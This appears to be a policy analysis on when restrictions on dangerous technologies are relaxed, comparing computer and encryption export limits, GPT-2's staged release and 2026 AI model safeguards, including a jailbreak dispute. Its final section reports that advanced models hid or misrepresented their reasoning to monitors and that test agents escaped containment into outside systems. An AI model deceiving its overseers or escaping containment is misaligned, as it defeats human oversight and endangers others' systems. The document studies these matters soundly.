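Biological skill has spread slowly compared with AI capabilities. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories could typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance after one year, undergraduates after five, and high school students after 12 or 13. Hacking ability, by contrast, reaches free AI models within months, and the main fear is that AI will make biological skill spread faster too.

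Building defences takes years too. In early 2020, after doubling its output, 3M was making about 100 million disposable N95 respirators a month worldwide. The US health department estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion in a severe year-long pandemic. At that rate, 3M would need nearly three years to make them. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, and at that pace three years would bring about 14 more versions. Germicidal light would probably take longer than respirators, because researchers would have to finish the safety studies, persuade expert bodies to raise their exposure limits and wait for better diodes before anyone could install it in buildings.

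Unlike the hospitals' gap, this one closes once the programme is finished, though it looks worse at first. Suppose the programme starts when a dangerous ability first appears and takes five years, and the ability reaches free models after six months. People are exposed for four and a half years, but the defences are then already in place for later abilities. A country buys respirators once and then maintains them, whereas the hospitals have to adjust to every generation of models.

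A restriction on AI alone could hardly last the four and a half years, because one open-weight release would end it. Most of that time would have to come from the other parts of Esvelt's "delay" and from the difficulty of laboratory work, which nearly all of Hong and colleagues' volunteers failed at. Better models may make that work easier.

### If nobody pays

Defining a target helps only if governments fund it, and their record is poor. The United States gave out most of the N95 respirators in its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and replaced few of them. Officials had a target, but in March 2020 the health department admitted that it had about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion respirators it thought the country might need. In August 2025 the same department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Those vaccines, unlike respirators, depend on the pathogen, but the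 decision does not suggest that the government is hurrying to prepare.

If AI developers had promised to restrict biological help until the stockpile was full, the restriction would have stayed in place even if no new model had raised the target. This is the first failure, permanent restriction, caused by a budget rather than by AI progress.

One hope is that employers will pay instead. Esvelt estimates that common infections cost the US economy about $300 billion a year, or $2,000 per worker. In 2022, far-UVC lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of the losses to pay for themselves. A reduction of a tenth, roughly what the Australian trial suggested, is worth about $200 per worker, so prices would have to fall five- to tenfold first. Stockpiled respirators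 save an employer nothing in an ordinary year, and Esvelt expects that only governments could buy enough of them.

A long restriction may also do less harm in biology than in software. Almost every organisation needs to find flaws in its own systems, but far fewer need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, and developers can check who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted version of the model. A university hospital could therefore cope with an unnecessarily long restriction more easily than a student or a small laboratory abroad, who may not pass the checks. This arrangement does not protect the 35 million workers, who would still be waiting for their respirators when an open-weight model with the same abilities came out.

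## How restrictions have been set, moved and lifted

If a restriction ended once 35 million workers had respirators, anyone could check whether it was time to lift it. Governments and AI companies have rarely attached such clear conditions to their restrictions. The longest records come from two older American policies, limits on exporting powerful computers and limits on exporting strong encryption.

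### Computers that outgrew their limits

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export powerful computers, because they could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield. Officials measured power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer, but by 1997 many personal computers exceeded that.

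The president kept raising the limit. The dates and levels below come mostly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

| Announced | Exports need a licence above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
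| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The later rows apply to civilian buyers in a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000. Close allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit doubled about every 15 months on average. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb officials used at the time, chips doubled in power about every 18 months.

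In 1997 an official of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration explained to Congress that the government could not control computers that were on general sale around the world. Its estimate of the lowest level it could control had risen from between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 to 7,000 in 1997. The official also said that some of the most sophisticated American weapons had been designed on computers running at far less than 2,000 MTOPS. A limit low enough to keep weapons designers from getting a useful computer would therefore have covered computers sold in ordinary shops.

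This was a marginal test, since officials raised the limit when a foreign buyer could get a similar machine anyway. They gave the same reason in October 2000, writing in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official record of rules, that widespread commercial availability made 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level". Nobody had to show that the United States was better prepared for a China or Russia with faster computers.

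The result was a rolling restriction, in which the fastest machines of the day always needed a licence while slower ones were gradually freed from the requirement. A Chinese university that wanted a 10,000 MTOPS computer needed a licence in 1996 but not after the change announced in July 1999. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, said the aim was to limit potential adversaries' access to the highest-end machines. That aim has no natural end date. In April of that year the Commerce Department adopted a new formula for measuring computer performance (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006) and kept controlling exports.

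### What the auditors objected to

In 1997, after American computers had turned up at a Chinese military research institute and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress tried to make the president justify each increase in the export limit for computers. Under the new law, the president had to report whether comparable computers were available from other countries, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The last requirement came closest to an assessment of whether the country could cope with the relaxation.

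GAO repeatedly found that the president's reports dealt mainly with the first question. Westin (2001), in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, told a Senate committee that computers below the new, higher limit of 85,000 MTOPS could handle all but four of the 194 militarily significant uses listed in a 1998 study for the government. The president's report did not mention this, or explain what it would mean for American security if Russia or China had such machines.

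The increase also came too early by the government's own reasoning. The Defense Department estimated that other countries would need almost another year to reach 85,000 MTOPS by linking weaker computers, so until then they could buy more computing power from American companies than they could build themselves.

The White House justified the next increase by telling Congress that computers running at 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would sell them. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) reports that auditors asked all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. They said they had not formally studied foreign suppliers because the industry had already made its case informally.

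The government replied, reasonably, that the limit no longer kept much computing power from anyone. Anybody could link ordinary computers into a cluster, and GAO's own *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported clusters reaching about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. But running a cluster took more work than buying a single machine, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that the two were not equivalent. Whether the last increases in the limit were premature depends partly on how much that difference mattered to a weapons laboratory, which GAO did not determine.

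In the same report, GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense work out what countermeasures the country needed against adversaries with better computers. Such a study could have become a measure of defensive maturity. The Defense and Commerce departments replied that they were already reviewing similar issues, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them. GAO also complained that officials justified an increase with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which it could not find clearly defined in any law or regulation.

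The controls sometimes stopped a sale. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent the government 3,764 notices of computers they planned to sell to sensitive countries. Officials asked for a full licence application in 204 cases and did not approve 165 of them, about 4 per cent of all notices. Some of these were not approved because the paperwork was incomplete. Nobody had assessed how much difference those sales would have made.

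### Encryption and the 40-bit key

The US government treated encryption as a weapon for most of the Cold War. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Restricting encryption differs from restricting a hacking model, because encryption protects whoever uses it, and the eavesdroppers had to prepare for its spread.

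A longer key makes encrypted messages harder to read, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. The limit on key length rose in steps:

- In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports with keys of up to 40 bits quickly. An ordinary computer of the time could break such a key in about a month.
- In 1996 it allowed 56 bits for two years, if the company promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a customer's key.
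- In 1998 it allowed 56 bits without the promise.
- In January 2000 it allowed keys of any length for most buyers, after a single technical review.

Breaking a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as breaking a 40-bit one. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would need 24 years to make up the difference, but the government raised the limit from 40 to 56 bits in six. Unlike the limit on computers, the limit on key length rose much faster than computing speed.

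The government made key recovery a condition for relaxing export restrictions on encryption, and if companies had met it, the agencies could have coped with stronger encryption. The government had tried something similar in 1993 with an 80-bit standard that gave it special access, but hardly anyone adopted it. In 1998 it stopped asking companies to promise key recovery, only two years after it had started. The same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration announced plans for an FBI-run centre to help police deal with encryption. This was adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, but the government relaxed the rules without waiting for the centre to open or testing whether it worked.

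Diffie and Landau attribute the change to other pressures. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and programmers abroad could add it to open-source software regardless of American law. European governments were loosening their own rules. A bill to relax the limits had passed five House committees by September 1999, when the administration announced that it would do much the same by regulation. The government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security built in, which its own export rules discouraged companies from making.

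The limits had also weakened defences in the United States. American computer companies made more than half of their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product, so their American customers often got the weak encryption too. A hospital in Ohio had worse protection for its records because of a rule aimed at foreign governments. Foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption could look for a non-American supplier.

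After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one senator called for new controls on encryption but dropped the idea within weeks. By then, ordinary products worldwide used strong encryption. Diffie and Landau judge that the export policy had worked for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time the restrictions had no agreed condition for ending them, and they ended because they had become too costly and too easy to evade.

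### GPT-2 and the 95 per cent detector

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

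The main worry was that people would use the model to mass-produce propaganda or spam, so the matching defence was software that could recognise machine-written text. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that this software would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

Such a high target makes sense for a website that receives a million articles written by people and 10,000 written by a machine:

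| Detector's accuracy on both kinds of text | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 100 |

With the 95 per cent detector, five out of six flagged articles would be the work of innocent people.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text in November. The company acknowledged that this was not accurate enough to use alone, and released the model anyway. It had never promised to wait for 99.9 per cent, the rate it estimated defenders needed, but by that estimate it opened access before they were ready.

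OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives several reasons for publishing the full model. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already published, so the release seemed to add little. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI also wanted to complete its staged release as a test case for future developers.

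Meanwhile, others were making the restriction less useful by replicating GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish the result in deliberate defiance of OpenAI.

A fixed accuracy target for a detector also does not account for improving models. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, and expected detection to become more difficult as models grew. A detector that reached 99.9 per cent on GPT-2 could still have failed on its successor. Researchers had time during the nine months to study bias, propaganda and detection, but they did not produce the defence that OpenAI had described.

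### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it wrote that releasing similar abilities more widely would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built them.

Seven days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic called Fable's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied, and had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Nine weeks passed between Anthropic withholding the first Mythos model and releasing a more capable successor with safeguards.

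The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic set them strictly to catch more harmful requests, so they also block many harmless ones. When they block a request to Fable, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic's condition for release therefore concerned the model, not how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, because attackers would then gain no unusual hacking skill from Fable and society would need no new defences against it. Anthropic wrote that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make successful jailbreaks either narrow in effect or very expensive to find.

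It is also hard for an outsider to check whether the safeguards are "highly robust". Before the launch, the US and UK governments, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking them, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This is good evidence of robustness, but the June announcement did not specify a test that the safeguards had to pass, so the company decided for itself when they were good enough.

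### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

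The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The jailbreak added little to what other models could already do. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government seems to have reacted to the failure of a safeguard, regardless of what the failure allowed. Anthropic objected that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything new. Such a rule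 would be a permanent restriction, because no developer knows how to meet it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

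Anthropic also committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, sharing information about serious jailbreaks, providing computing power for government research, and working towards a common industry standard. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

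Defences changed little in those 18 days. If anything, defenders were worse off, because the order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, whom the model was meant to help. American organisations got it back first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including foreign ones. Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview.

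*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the order was aimed at the wrong thing, because the jailbreak was shown on a system, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt doing a particular task, while the government restricted the model. There was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do, so companies and officials improvised. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks came out of this dispute.

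The episode also shows an advantage of models that a company hosts itself. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, so if it had opened access too early, it could have partly undone the mistake. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after publishing its parameters, and the US government could not recall encryption software that programmers around the world had already copied.

### Versions for vetted defenders

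Anthropic repeated the arrangement in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model. The public gets it with strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and approved organisations can get it without some of them.

OpenAI sells separate versions of its models to defenders. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber moved from a preview to a "full release" on 22 June. The full release was open only to verified defenders, with extra monitoring. OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders.

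GPT-5.5-Cyber is only slightly more skilled than the public GPT-5.5. It scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws, and the public model scored 81.8 per cent. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive, meaning it will do authorised security work that the public model would refuse. The restriction therefore mostly limits what the model will do for a given customer. An attacker who persuaded the public model to cooperate would get most of the same skill, so how well the restriction works depends on the public model's safeguards and on the checks on customers.

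These programmes address the objection that restricting AI delays defenders as well as attackers. They also leave the companies, and in June the government, to decide who counts as a defender. A hospital's software supplier in another country might pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks and then lose access because of its nationality.

### The conditions compared

| Case | Restricted item | Stated condition for relaxing | What preceded relaxation | Measure of society's defences |
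|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1992–2006 | Exports above a speed limit | Similar machines on sale elsewhere; from 1997 also a report on military uses and security | Faster ordinary machines and requests from industry | None, although GAO asked for a study of countermeasures |
| Encryption, 1992–2000 | Exports above a key length | Promise of key recovery, from 1996 to 1998 | Online commerce, foreign and open-source software, pressure from Congress | None, although the government planned an FBI support centre |
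| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions | None fixed in advance | Replication by others and no strong evidence of misuse | Detection accuracy, which fell short |
| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | The whole model | Highly robust safeguards | A successor, Fable 5, with safeguards | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June 2026 | Use by foreign nationals | None in the letter, by Anthropic's account | A new classifier, government tests and commitments from Anthropic | None |
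| Mythos 5.2, from November 2026 | The version with fewer safeguards | Approval of each organisation | No general release by early December | None for society; checks on each applicant |
| OpenAI's cyber models, from 2026 | The more permissive versions | Verification as a defender | No general release by early December | None for society; checks on each applicant |

Only one of the seven cases, GPT-2, had a published number for how good a defence had to be, and OpenAI released the model without reaching it. In the others, the people in charge asked whether the restriction still worked, whether it was too burdensome, or whether the product itself had become safer. These questions are sensible, and easier to answer than whether hospitals could withstand an attack, but the answers can all be reassuring while hospitals are still exposed.

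There is clearer evidence that restrictions were relaxed too early than that relaxing them caused harm. Auditors showed that the government raised the computer limits without assessing the consequences, but they did not identify a weapon that a foreign laboratory built as a result. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2. This may mean that the restrictions were stricter than necessary, or that much of the damage would be secret or hard to trace. GPT-2 is also weak evidence about current models, since it could not hack anything.

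### Restricting abilities instead of models

The versions with and without safeguards resemble the rolling restriction on computers. But the Commerce Department held back whole machines, while Anthropic lets everyone use its newest model for most purposes from the day it launches and blocks certain abilities.

Fable is allowed to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, so the abilities it blocks depend on what those models can do. Suppose that in June only Mythos 5 could find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and that by December several free models could too. If Anthropic updated its safeguards, Fable would then be allowed to find such flaws, while a later Mythos model would have other abilities that Fable had to block. Vetted users would always get the newest abilities first, and the public would eventually get each one.

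If that happens, attackers' access to free models will determine when the restriction moves, no matter how quickly the hospitals patch. The limits on computers worked in a similar way, but AI companies might have to revise their rules every few months, whereas the Commerce Department once went three and a half years without raising its limits.

So far the evidence of movement towards open access is mixed. Anthropic loosened Fable's blocks on biology in August, but the classifier that ended the June dispute tightened restrictions by blocking behaviour that, in Anthropic's own tests, much weaker models could already produce. A company under pressure from its government may keep an ability restricted after attackers have it, because removing a safeguard is politically harder than adding one.

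Fable's blocks on harmless requests have the same effect. A hospital programmer looking for an ordinary mistake in the hospital's code may get a weaker model than an attacker who has modified a free one. Vetting can solve this for hospitals that apply and qualify. Anthropic has said it intends to expand a verification programme to give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks.

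### Models that may never come out

All of these cases assume that developers want to release their models eventually. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on the news site Axios that many employees at the two companies did not believe the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

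The sources were anonymous, and neither company announced such a policy. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

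The debate concerns a different danger from the one that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The fear in April was that criminals would use the model before defenders had fixed their software, whereas the employees in November feared that developers could not control the models. Sources told Axios that the most advanced models had in some cases hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. A restriction based on this fear would end when researchers found reliable ways to control the models, not when hospitals patched faster, and nobody has defined what would count as reliable.

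That makes permanent restriction more likely than in any of the earlier cases. The limits on computers and encryption gave way largely because foreign suppliers and ordinary buyers could get round them. A model that exists only on its developer's computers is harder to get round, at least until a rival builds an equivalent. The developer would also have a commercial reason to keep the model to itself, because it could use it in its own research or sell the results. Axios describes one option, in which companies keep the models and offer outsiders products built on them, in fields such as science and mathematics.

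Keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test escaped the environments meant to contain them and reached other organisations' systems. Mills attributes some of the most shocking incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

A hospital would get no warning of such an accident, because developers usually announce a model's abilities after testing them. Developers can reduce the risk by testing models on networks with no internet connection, watching the tests as they run and limiting what each agent is allowed to do. These precautions have to be in place before the first test, long before anyone decides on a release. They matter more as testing spreads. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to its strongest models so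 that they could run their own tests. This lets someone other than the developer judge a model before release, but the model also runs in more places before anyone knows how dangerous it is.
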